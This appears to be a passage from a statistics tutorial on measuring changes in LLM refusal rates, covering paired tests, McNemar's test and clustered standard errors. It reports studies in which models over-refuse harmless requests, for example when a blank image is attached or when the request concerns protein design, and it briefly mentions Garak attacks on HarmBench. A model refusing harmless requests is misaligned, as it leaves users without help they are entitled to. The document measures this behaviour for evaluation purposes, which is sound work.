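At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Miller advises against using this setting and asking each prompt once to try to remove the sampling noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Miller gives an example that also applies to refusals.

Suppose the model must answer "yes" or "no", and "no" counts as a refusal. At temperature 1, the prompts' refusal probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and sampling noise adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, every probability above one-half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between prompts to 1/4, so an estimate from one response per prompt is no more precise than at temperature 1. Repeating each prompt at temperature 1 could bring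 the variance per prompt down towards 1/12, but repeating it at temperature 0 would leave the variance at 1/4.

Lowering the temperature can also change the refusal rate. If the prompts' refusal probabilities are spread evenly from one-third to 1 at temperature 1, the refusal rate is 67% at that temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

Sampling at temperature 0 is a bigger problem for comparisons, because it can make the gap between conditions much smaller or much larger than the one users experience. If a profile raises the probability of refusing a prompt from 20% to 40%, users at temperature 1 will see refusals double, but at temperature 0 the model answers in both conditions. A rise from 45% to 55% would look like a change from never refusing to always refusing at temperature 0.

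Models are not fully consistent even at temperature 0, where Larsen found more than one label for 5% to 12% of prompts. Some of this variation came from tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations, and some came from the judge, which sometimes labeled responses inconsistently.

When a single word determines the label, Miller suggests using the model's probability for that word instead of sampling a response. This removes the sampling noise without changing the temperature. This method rarely works for refusals, because a judge usually needs the whole response to recognise one.

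### How large is the sampling noise in practice?

The best number of answers per prompt (K) depends on the ratio of sampling noise to the variation in the effect across prompts, and most measurements of that ratio come from capability tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on the same questions, split the variance of each difference into these two parts, and found that sampling noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling.

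The imbalance was even greater for two versions of a model that had started from the same point in training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about one-sixth of the standard error from sampling. With one answer per task, the two versions differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. After Wang averaged over five successive checkpoints of each version, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

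Wang's explanation is that models with similar overall scores tend to do badly on the same questions. Differences in difficulty then mostly cancel when we subtract one model's score from the other's, while sampling noise does not. Temperature changes how much each source of noise contributes, as in the yes-or-no example. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions contributed more at temperature 0.2 and sampling contributed more at 0.8, but the total noise was about the same.

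These tests compare different models on correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. By contrast, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that for eight of nine models, 74% to 95% of the variance in per-item effects on refusal came from real differences between items.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jordan first averaged ten responses per prompt and condition, which removed nine-tenths of the sampling noise. With single responses, the share of real heterogeneity in the same data would be roughly 22% to 66%. In the running example, it is 28% with one response and 79% with ten, which fits both findings. Still, repeats had limited value in Jordan's data. For Claude Opus 5 and 60 prompts, going from one response to ten narrowed the 95% interval only from ±12.9 to ±8.6 points.

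The share of total variance that comes from repeated generation differs between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) puts it at 11% to 34%. An evaluator who needs the share for a particular set of prompts should therefore measure it in a pilot.

A pilot can start with two responses per prompt in each condition. The sampling noise in each condition is half the share of prompts on which the two responses disagree. The effect heterogeneity is the variance across prompts of the averaged differences between conditions, minus the summed sampling noise of both conditions divided by K. With K = 5 in the running example, this gives 0.0291 − 0.0100 = 0.0191. Skipping the subtraction would overstate the heterogeneity by about half, and adding prompts to the pilot wouldn't reduce this bias. On MATH500 with K = 5, Wang found that uncorrected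 estimates were still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

All of this assumes that repeated responses are independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for AI agents. One possible reason is that a provider changes the model or its settings between runs, which shifts many responses at once. If the evaluator runs one condition on Monday and the other on Tuesday, they can't distinguish such a shift from an effect of the profile, and increasing K won't average it out. Alternating between conditions throughout data collection largely avoids this problem.

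## What is gained by asking the same prompts in both conditions?

The evaluator in the running example asked the same 400 prompts with and without the profile. Treating the two sets of responses as independent gives the 3-point gap a standard error of 2.4 points, too large for the gap to be significant. Comparing the two responses to each prompt requires no extra data and reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, which makes the gap significant.

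### Why only 28 prompts matter

Each prompt has one of four outcomes, and the difference is again its score with the profile minus its score without it:

| | With profile | Without profile | Prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | refusal | refusal | 40 | 0 |
| *b* | refusal | answer | 20 | +1 |
| *c* | answer | refusal | 8 | −1 |
| *d* | answer | answer | 332 | 0 |

The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 12/400. Prompts that get the same label in both conditions affect it only through *n*, so all the evidence about its direction comes from the 28 discordant pairs, the prompts refused in only one condition.

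A model can respond differently to the same prompt by chance, so a discordant pair is not by itself evidence of an effect. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether making models cheaper to run degrades them, points out that such flips often occur even when the model is unchanged. If two runs of the same condition disagree on 20 of the 400 prompts, as assumed earlier, most of the 28 discordant pairs could be sampling noise. But noise is equally likely to go in either direction, so the evidence for an effect is the imbalance of 20 to 8.

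Prompts that a model always refuses or always answers add nothing to a paired test. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) used 300 pairs of requests for a text justifying digital abuse of a woman. The two requests in each pair differed only in whether she was the user's partner or someone the user barely knew. ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often with the partner version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 10.8 times. The other four models almost never refused either version, so the paired comparison was uninformative for them.

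Lyu and colleagues chose more requests of the kinds that models had sometimes answered in an earlier stage. This produces more discordant pairs without favouring either condition, but the size of the gap then applies only to the selected requests, not to abusive requests in general.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the profile has no effect and the model refuses a given prompt with probability *p* in both conditions. The chance of a refusal only with the profile is then *p*(1 − *p*), the same as the chance of a refusal only without it, so each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how surprising a split of 20 to 8 would be in 28 tosses. The test has four common versions.

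The exact test adds up the probabilities of each number of heads from 0 to 8 in 28 tosses, which gives 0.0178. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.036.

The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split. The probability of exactly 8 heads is 0.0116. Removing half of that from each direction lowers the p-value by 0.0116, to 0.024.

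The chi-square test replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a normal approximation. Its statistic is

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 144/28 = 5.14

This is the square of 2.27, the number of standard errors between the observed split and an even one, and the p-value is 0.023.

The continuity-corrected test subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. The statistic falls to 121/28, or 4.32, and the p-value rises to 0.038.

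All four p-values are below 0.05, but only just. Suppose the judge had labelled one more profile response as an answer, so that the split was 19 to 8:

| Version | p-value, 20 to 8 | p-value, 19 to 8 | Fewest discordant pairs that can be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.036 | 0.052 | 6 |
| Mid-p | 0.024 | 0.036 | 5 |
| Chi-square | 0.023 | 0.034 | 4 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.038 | 0.054 | 6 |

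The last column assumes that all the discordant pairs go in the same direction. In the exact test, *m* such pairs give a p-value of 2/2ᵐ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. An evaluator with 10,000 prompts and five discordant pairs therefore can't get a significant result from the exact test.

The exact test is strict because its p-values come in steps. With 27 discordant pairs, a split of 20 to 7 gives a p-value of 0.019 and a split of 19 to 8 gives 0.052, with nothing in between, so a 5% threshold produces false positives only 1.9% of the time.

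Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the actual false positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. With a 5% threshold, the averages were 2.0% for the exact test, 1.9% for the continuity-corrected test, 3.5% for mid-p and 4.3% for chi-square. Many scenarios had outcome rates near 0% or 100%, which pulls these averages down. The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, while the chi-square test's did in 29% of scenarios but never went above 5.4%. The exact test's strictness also reduces its power. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for the mid-p test.

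Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p test, or the chi-square test for anyone who accepts slightly too many false positives. They advise against the exact and continuity-corrected tests in all situations. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to evaluating clinical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples. But *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected test otherwise.

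The exact test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, while the mid-p test is only known to stay below 5% in the scenarios that someone has checked. That guarantee seems to matter little for refusal rates, since label errors can easily distort the results more than a false positive rate of 5.1% would. Mid-p is a sensible default, but the evaluator should choose the version of the test before seeing the data, because the threshold doesn't limit false positives as intended if they pick the smallest of four p-values.

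The same applies to one-sided tests, which count a change in only one direction as a finding. *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends a one-sided exact test because the test is meant only to detect deterioration. In the running example, a one-sided test would halve the exact p-value to 0.018, but it would be legitimate only if the evaluator had decided in advance to ignore a fall in refusals.

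### How large is the gap?

McNemar's test gives a p-value but not a range for the size of the effect. For that, we need the standard error of the 400 differences, which follows from their variance of 0.0691. In terms of the counts, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √27.64/400 = 1.31 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

Miller's formula for comparing two models is the same calculation. It takes the difference in score on each question, divides the variance of those differences by the number of questions, and takes the square root. Miller computes the variance with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which changes the standard error here from 1.314 to 1.316 points. The chi-square version of McNemar's test is also nearly the same, but it assumes the true gap is zero and so leaves out the (*b* − *c*)²/*n* term, which gives a standard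 error of 1.32 points.

The gain from pairing comes from the tendency of the model to refuse the same prompts in both conditions. As Miller shows, the paired variance equals the unpaired variance minus twice the covariance of the two scores. The covariance is the share of prompts refused both times minus the product of the two refusal rates, or 0.10 − 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.082. So the variance per prompt is

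0.1056 + 0.1275 − 2 × 0.082 = 0.0691

Asking the same prompts in both conditions removes 70% of the variance in the estimated difference between refusal rates. An evaluator who used different prompts in each condition would need about 1,350 prompts per condition to get the same precision. The gain would be smaller if the model's responses were noisier, because random flips between refusing and complying in one condition are unrelated to those in the other.

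A reader can't work out the paired standard error from two refusal rates and their separate error bars. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.71 here. For refusals, publishing *b*, *c* and *n* is simpler, and a reader can calculate the gap, its standard error and all four p-values from them.

The usual interval has the same weakness for a difference as for a single rate. If there are no discordant pairs, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Newcombe's interval starts from the two Wilson intervals instead. In the running example, these run from 11.8% to 18.8% with the profile and from 9.2% to 15.6% without it. The lower limit for the gap depends on how far the higher rate could fall and how far the lower rate could rise. These distances are *u* = 3.17 points and *v* = 3.55 points. With a correlation of *φ* = 0.71, the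 lower limit is

3 − √(*u*² − 2*φuv* + *v*²) = 0.4 points

The upper limit, calculated the same way from the other two distances, is 5.7 points. A variant called method 10 first reduces the correlation slightly, which raises the upper limit to 5.8. The choice of interval hardly matters here, but it does matter when one of the rates is near 0% or 100%.

Paired data also have their own odds ratio, *b*/*c*, which here is 20/8, or 2.5. Its exact 95% interval runs from 1.05 to 6.6, which is the Clopper-Pearson interval for 20 out of 28 converted to odds. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this odds ratio to compare how models perform on the same 164 programming problems under different instructions.

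The total refusal rates gave an odds ratio of only 1.29, whereas *b*/*c* was 2.5. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose the model refuses a prompt with probability *p*₀ without the profile and *p*₁ with it. The chance of a refusal only with the profile is *p*₁(1 − *p*₀), and the chance of a refusal only without it is *p*₀(1 − *p*₁). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio for that prompt, so if the profile multiplies the odds by the same factor for every prompt, *b*/*c* estimates that factor. The overall odds change less because most prompts have a refusal probability near 0 or 1, where even a large change in odds barely changes the probability. Refusals rose by only 25% with the profile, though a reader could easily take 2.5 to mean that the model refuses 2.5 times as often.

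### A blank image attached to unchanged requests

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested whether models that accept images refuse more often when a request comes with an irrelevant one. They sent the text of each request alone and then the same text with a blank white canvas, using the same canvas for every request. They used 100 paired prompts at each of three levels of sensitivity and compared refusals with the exact version of McNemar's test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the canvas. With the canvas, its refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% on harmless requests that sound suspicious, and from 3% to 36% on harmless requests about the same topics as a set of harmful ones.

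A rise of 51 points doesn't need a paired test, since it is almost nine standard errors even if we treat the two sets of responses as unrelated. Pairing matters for the smaller effects. The canvas also reduced the number of harmful requests, out of 100, that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fulfilled from 11 to 5. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.12, but the exact paired test gives 0.031 because all six discordant pairs went in the same direction. For GPT-4o mini the number fell from 6 to 1, and all five discordant pairs again went in the same direction. The exact test gives 0.063, the lowest p-value it can produce with five discordant pairs, while the mid-p test would give 0.031.

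Paired comparisons can also rule out explanations. An image makes the input longer, and a model might refuse more when it has more to process. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, which they ran themselves, by adding irrelevant text that took up as much of the input as a large canvas. The model refused 54% of the harmless borderline requests with the extra text and 86% with the canvas. In 33 of the 34 discordant pairs, the model refused only with the canvas, and in the other it refused only with the text (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹), so length can't explain the effect on this model.

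A small change in the data can move a result across the significance threshold. In one of their weaker results, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 10 points more often when they attached a line drawing instead of a blank canvas, with a p-value of 0.021. When they repeated the comparison, the gap was 9 points and the p-value was 0.064, so they concluded that the first result had not replicated. With 100 prompts, these figures are possible only if the discordant pairs split 13 to 3 the first time and 14 to 5 the second. These splits are almost the same, and both are significant under the mid-p test, which gives a p-value of 0.041 for the second.

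There are still good reasons to doubt the effect. None of the ten images in the repeat had a significant effect on this model. When a second judge relabelled the original responses, the first gap was 8 points (p = 0.096). The data are compatible with either a modest effect of the line drawing or no effect.

Pairing doesn't protect against changes in the model between runs. Although Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 54% and 53% of the same prompts without an image on three occasions. They therefore compared only responses from the same run and sent the requests for both conditions at the same time. They also checked three models by shuffling the requests from both conditions into a single batch, and the gaps differed from the original ones by at most 4 points.

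Nor does pairing make the prompts representative. The first 100 borderline prompts came from the top of a file sorted by category, so they covered only deception and harassment, two of the benchmark's ten categories. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and repeated the test on three models with 30 prompts from each category:

| Model | Gap in first sample (points) | Gap across ten categories (points) |
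|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 | 34.7 |

By chance, the first sample's estimate was nearly right for two models, but it was far from correct for the third. Even for Claude, where the average hardly changed, the effect ranged from 20 points on unethical conduct to 80 on deception. The very small p-values from the first sample did not indicate that eight categories were missing.

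Pairing doesn't remove the bias that arises when a judge's errors differ between conditions. Zhang and colleagues checked for such a difference using 100 human-labelled responses from a related experiment. The judge overstated refusals by 4.1 points for text alone and 7.8 points with an image, a difference of 3.8 points with a 95% interval from −8.3 to 15.9. A bias near the upper end of that interval could account for a 9-point rise but not a 51-point one.

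### What to do with several responses per prompt

McNemar's test needs one label per prompt and condition. With K responses per prompt in each condition, the evaluator can instead average each prompt's responses within each condition and run a paired t-test on the differences between the two averages. The test divides the mean difference by its standard error. In the running example with K = 5, the standard error would be 0.85 points. If the gap were still 3 points, it would be 3.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0005.

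A sign-flip test avoids the normal approximation. Suppose six prompts have differences of +0.6, +0.4, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.2, which total 1.4. If the profile has no effect, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, 10 give a total at least as far from zero as 1.4, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.16. With one response per prompt, every difference is 1, −1 or 0. Only the discordant pairs then affect the total, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1 if the profile has no effect. This makes the sign-flip test the same as the exact McNemar test, and it would give 0.036 for the running example.

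Checking every pattern is feasible only for small samples. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) checks them all for samples of up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 random patterns for a sample of 36.

The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. This holds if the profile affects no prompt, but it may not hold if the profile's effects only average to zero, for example because it raises refusal sharply on a few prompts and lowers it slightly on many. The distinction rarely matters with 400 prompts but can matter with ten.

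Another option is to give each prompt its most common label in each condition and use McNemar's test. This is easy to explain but throws away information. With K = 5, a rise from zero to two refusals has no effect, while a rise from two to three counts as a complete change.

Averaging over the wrong unit can change the result. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compared methods on the same questions and the same 100 pools of model output. In one comparison, the difference was significant with one value per pool but not with one value per question. The per-pool test shows only that the result would hold for new pools with the same questions.

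### Three or more conditions

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to several conditions, such as no profile and two different profiles. With *k* conditions, let *G* be the number of refusals in a condition and *L* the number of conditions in which the model refused a particular prompt. Then

Q = (*k* − 1)(*k* Σ*G*² − (Σ*G*)²)/(*k* Σ*L* − Σ*L*²)

The sums of *G* run over the conditions and the sums of *L* over the prompts. The numerator grows as the condition totals move apart. Each prompt contributes *L*(*k* − *L*) to the denominator, which is zero if the model refused it in every condition or in none. So Q, like McNemar's test, leaves out prompts whose outcome was the same in every condition. With two conditions, Q is 144/28 for the running example, which equals the earlier chi-square statistic.

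If no condition has an effect, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. A significant result means that at least one condition differs from the others, but it doesn't show which one. Researchers therefore usually follow it with McNemar tests on pairs of conditions, adjusted for the number of tests. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* does this for five models answering the same 100 questions about orthodontics.

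### Why repeats and profiles don't belong in one table

Entering every response in a single McNemar table gives many more discordant pairs, but it treats repeated responses to the same prompt as independent. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefusalBench*, which compared three versions of Claude Opus on 141 prompts about protein design. They collected five responses per prompt from each version and matched them by number, first with first and second with second, which gave 703 complete sets. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 75.0% of the time, and version 4.7 refused 90.9%. Between 4.6 and 4.7, the discordant pairs split 112 to 1. Cochran's Q for all three versions was 212.

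Weidener and colleagues also report the most common label for each prompt. By that label, version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on every prompt. These counts give a Q of 46 instead of 212. The 112 discordant pairs are essentially the same 23 prompts counted five times, since the model nearly always gave the same kind of response when a prompt was repeated.

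The conclusion still holds, because a split of 23 to 0 has an exact p-value of about 2 in 10 million. Version 4.7 clearly refuses more of these prompts, and 21 of the 23 were requests about harmless human proteins. With a smaller effect, counting each repeat separately could have produced a false finding. If three prompts all change in the same direction, the exact p-value is 0.25. If they do so in all five repeats, pooling the repeats gives a split of 15 to 0 and a p-value of 0.00006.

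A similar problem arises when several profiles share a baseline. Suppose an evaluator compares ten profiles with one set of responses generated without a profile, and the model refuses a certain prompt 20% of the time with or without a profile. If the baseline response to that prompt happens to be a refusal, about eight of the ten profile responses will be answers. A pooled table would count about eight discordant pairs in the same direction, although they all result from one chance refusal.

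Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, compared the answers of 33 patients with those of a relative on up to 24 yes-or-no questions per topic. They point out that McNemar's test assumes independent pairs and would understate the standard error here, so they used an adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues. For refusals, let *D* be the number of a prompt's pairs with a refusal only in the profile condition, minus the number with a refusal only in the other condition, divided by its total number of pairs. The adjusted statistic is

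(Σ*D*)²/Σ*D*²

With one pair per prompt, this is the ordinary McNemar statistic. With more pairs, *D* is the average difference for the prompt, so the test is nearly the same as a paired t-test on prompt averages. If 23 prompts change in the same direction in every repeat, the statistic is 23, however many repeats there are. With five repeats, an ordinary McNemar test would give 115 because it counts each repeat as a separate pair.

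A sign-flip test can make the same correction by giving all the pairs from one prompt the same sign. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that set up software, flips the signs for whole families of related tasks together. With ten profiles, either method gives a valid test of their average effect on prompts like these. Both treat the ten profiles as fixed, so neither accounts for how the effect might differ with ten others.

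## Do related prompts count as separate evidence?

The paired analysis gave the 3-point gap a standard error of 1.31 points and an interval from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Those figures assume that the 400 prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator wrote 80 requests and worded each one five ways. If the profile makes the model refuse one wording, it will often make the model refuse the others too. Five wordings of one request therefore provide less evidence about the profile than five unrelated requests would, so the true standard error is larger than 1.31 points.

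### Where related prompts come from

Many test sets are made by varying a smaller number of original prompts. An author may paraphrase each prompt, translate it, or fill a sentence template with different topics. For example, Garg and colleagues put each of their 399 prompts into six languages, so the six versions of a prompt form a cluster.

Related prompts can be harder to identify when a model writes them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models misuse stored memories about a user. A generator model started from a set of themes, then repeatedly varied its own earlier items by changing a memory, the strength of a belief or the wording of the user's question. The search favoured variations that made models fail. Two of the 500 final items may therefore come from the same original item and exploit the same weakness. To account for this, an analyst needs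 a column recording the original item behind each final one.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation between two observations drawn at random from the same cluster. If *ρ* is 0, they agree no more often than they would by chance, and if *ρ* is 1, they are always the same.

Let each difference between conditions have variance *σ*², and let each cluster contain *m* prompts. The variance of a cluster's total has two parts. The *m* differences contribute *σ*² each, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different prompts contributes a covariance of *ρσ*²:

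*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Independent prompts would give a variance of only *mσ*². The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, also multiplies the variance of the overall gap if the clusters are independent of each other.

With five wordings per request and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises from 1.31 to 1.31 × √2.2 = 1.95 points. The interval now includes zero, running from about −0.8 to 6.8 points, and the p-value is 0.12. The 400 prompts provide about as much information as 400/2.2, or 182, unrelated ones. The interval would include zero for any *ρ* above about 0.09.

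Adding more paraphrases does not solve the problem either. As *m* grows, the variance of the gap approaches *ρσ*² divided by the number of requests. With 80 requests, the standard error cannot fall below 1.61 points, so a 3-point gap would not be significant with any number of wordings.

The same formula applies to repeated samples, where each prompt is a cluster. For the 12% refusal rate, differences between prompts made up 76% of the variance, so *ρ* is 0.76 for responses to the same prompt. Five responses per prompt give a design effect of 4.05, which raises the standard error from the pooled 0.73 points to the correct 1.46.

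The relevant *ρ* is the correlation between labels when estimating a single refusal rate, but for a paired comparison it is the correlation between the differences between conditions, which can be much lower. For example, a model might refuse all five wordings of a weapons request in both conditions, so that the labels agree perfectly but every difference is zero.

Sampling noise also limits *ρ*, because chance variation in one response is unrelated to chance variation in another. Under the noise assumed earlier, real variation in the effect made up only 28% of the variance in single-response differences, so *ρ* could be no higher than 0.28 even if the profile had the same effect on all five wordings. The figure of 0.3 therefore requires slightly less noise and wordings that behave almost identically. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces noise and raises *ρ*, so a value from single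 responses doesn't apply to averages.

Clusters often differ in size, and large ones increase the standard error disproportionately. When sizes differ, *m* in the formula should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*, rather than the average size. If 40 requests had one wording each and 40 had nine, the average would still be five, but *m* would be 8.2 and the standard error 2.3 points.

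### The clustered standard error

The design effect is useful for planning, but once the data are in, the evaluator can calculate the standard error without choosing a value for *ρ*. Let *xᵢ* be the difference for one prompt (1, 0 or −1) and *x̄* the average difference. Miller gives this formula for paired comparisons:

standard error = √(Σ Σ Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*xⱼ* − *x̄*)) / *n*

The outer sum runs over the clusters, and the two inner sums run over all prompts *i* and *j* in the same cluster. To see what the terms do, suppose the 28 discordant pairs fall among the 80 requests like this:

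| Net change in refusals over five wordings | Requests |
|---|---|
| +4 | 1 |
| +3 | 2 |
| +2 | 2 |
| +1 | 6 |
| 0 | 64 |
| −1 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 |

The 400 terms where *i* and *j* are the same prompt are squared deviations. They sum to 27.64, which alone would give the ordinary standard error of 1.31 points. The other 1,600 terms each multiply the deviations of two different wordings of a request. A term is positive when the two wordings deviate in the same direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. These terms add 32.56, bringing the total to 60.2 and the standard error to √60.2/400, or 1.94 points.

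Dividing the average of the 1,600 cross-terms (0.0204) by the variance (0.0691) also gives an estimate of *ρ*, 0.29. If the wordings were unrelated, the cross-terms would roughly cancel and leave the ordinary standard error. If the wordings of each request always agreed, the request would count as a single observation. Miller describes the formula as a sliding scale between these cases.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to add up the differences for each request, subtract the average total of 0.15 from each total, square the results and sum them. The sign-flip test must also group prompts by request. Flipping the signs of all five wordings of a request together gives a p-value of 0.17, compared with 0.036 for the exact test on separate prompts.

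### The cluster bootstrap

For clustered data, the bootstrap has to resample whole clusters:

1. Group all the responses by request, keeping both conditions together.
2. Draw 80 requests at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. For each request drawn, take all five wordings and their labels in both conditions.
4. Calculate the gap from this new dataset.
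5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Use the standard deviation of the gaps as the standard error, and the range between their 2.5% and 97.5% points as the interval.

In the running example, this procedure also gives a standard error of about 1.94 points. Drawing 400 individual prompts in step 2 would break up the groups and give 1.31 points again. Drawing the two conditions separately would ignore the pairing.

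The cluster bootstrap is most useful for quantities with no convenient formula, such as the ratio of two refusal rates or an average over several measures.

### Which level to cluster on

Clusters should be the units that a repeat of the study would draw afresh. If the evaluator would write 80 new requests, the cluster is the request. Clustering by request also accounts for repeated samples, since all the responses to one prompt belong to the same request. Clustering only by prompt would account for repeated samples but not for the agreement between different wordings of the same request.

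Whether a grouping counts as a cluster depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the prompts cover 16 policy areas. If the claim concerns only those areas and a repeat of the study would use them again, the areas aren't clusters. If the evaluator wants to generalize to new areas, the areas are clusters, much as Neuhof and Benjamini treated the subjects of MMLU as a sample of possible subjects. If the claim concerns only these exact 400 prompts, the only noise that matters comes from sampling the model's responses, so there is no need to cluster by request.

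Prompts built from templates can be related in two ways. If an author puts 20 topics into 20 sentence templates, each prompt shares a template with 19 others and a topic with another 19. Clustering by only one of these ignores the other. The usual solution is to add the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by topic, then subtract the unclustered variance, which the sum counts twice.

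Some benchmarks don't record which prompts are related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, inferred the groups from the prompts' text. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped prompts with similar numbers. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined showed some clustering, including three parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. In their tests with attacks from the security tool Garak, the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

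In those figures, each inferred cluster is one observation, which makes sense only if the attack is equally likely to succeed with every prompt in the cluster. Similar text doesn't guarantee that, since changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Still, inferred clusters are better than none, and they closely matched human judgements of which prompts were independent.

Llewellyn and colleagues also give every cluster equal weight, however many prompts it contains. For one model and type of attack, their method lowered the estimated success rate from 31% to 26%. When clusters differ in size, the evaluator has to decide whether a request with nine wordings should count nine times, as in Miller's formula, or once. Either choice is valid, but the first gives an average over prompts and the second an average over requests.

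### Why both conditions belong in one cluster

Analysts often estimate the gap by running a regression on the long table, which has one row per response. The regression has a term for the condition and a separate baseline for each request. Clustering by the combination of request and condition makes the standard error too small, because it puts a request's five responses with the profile in one cluster and the five without it in another. In the running example, the standard error would be about 1.4 points instead of 1.94, and the interval would wrongly exclude zero.

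The error comes from treating each request's responses with and without the profile as separate clusters. Suppose a request's gap is 20 points above the average gap. Once the regression fits a baseline for that request, half of the excess appears in the responses with the profile (+10) and half in those without it (−10). The formula should take the difference between the two before squaring, which gives 20² = 400. Squaring them separately gives 10² + 10² = 200. This halves the estimated variance, so the standard error is too small by a factor of √2.

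de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, show this for economic experiments that match villages in pairs and treat one village in each pair. With the wrong clusters, a test at the 5% threshold finds an effect that isn't there up to 16.5% of the time. All eight paired experiments in their survey had clustered by village instead of by pair. When de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar re-ran 371 regressions from these experiments with pairs as clusters, a third of the significant effects disappeared.

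A refusal study gives every prompt both conditions, with no random assignment, but the same halving occurs. Leaving out the baselines doesn't help, because the standard error then tends to be too large, as in an unpaired analysis. The exception is a study with one response per prompt in each condition and a baseline for every prompt, where the software's routine correction for the number of baselines supplies the missing factor of √2. It is simpler to avoid the issue by calculating one difference per prompt first, since each difference already combines the two conditions.

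### Too few clusters

The clustered formula works well with many clusters, but with few it makes results look significant too often. One reason is that it measures each cluster's deviation from the average of those same clusters, which makes the deviations slightly too small. Another is that a variance estimated from a few cluster totals is very uncertain, and when the estimate happens to be low, an ordinary result looks significant.

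If clusters are the same size and their totals are roughly normal, a test that uses the formula and the usual cutoff of 1.96 produces false positives about 5.5% of the time with 80 clusters, 10% with ten and 15% with five. Under the same assumptions, the rate falls to the intended 5% if we multiply the standard error by √(*G*/(*G* − 1)), where *G* is the number of clusters, and take the cutoff from a t distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten clusters, these changes make the confidence interval 22% wider.

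Refusal data rarely meet the assumption that totals are normally distributed, because most requests show no change. In the running example, only 16 of the 80 requests have a net change, and all the evidence about direction comes from those 16. If a profile affected just three requests, the 77 unchanged ones would not make the formula trustworthy. The sign-flip test on whole clusters is a useful check, although it can't reach significance if fewer than six clusters changed.

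Standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, which is also a reason not to cluster at the highest level just to be safe. If an evaluator grouped 80 requests into five broad topics, the standard error would be hardly reliable, even though the evaluator could have estimated the correlation between related prompts without that grouping.

### How much does clustering matter in practice?

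Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

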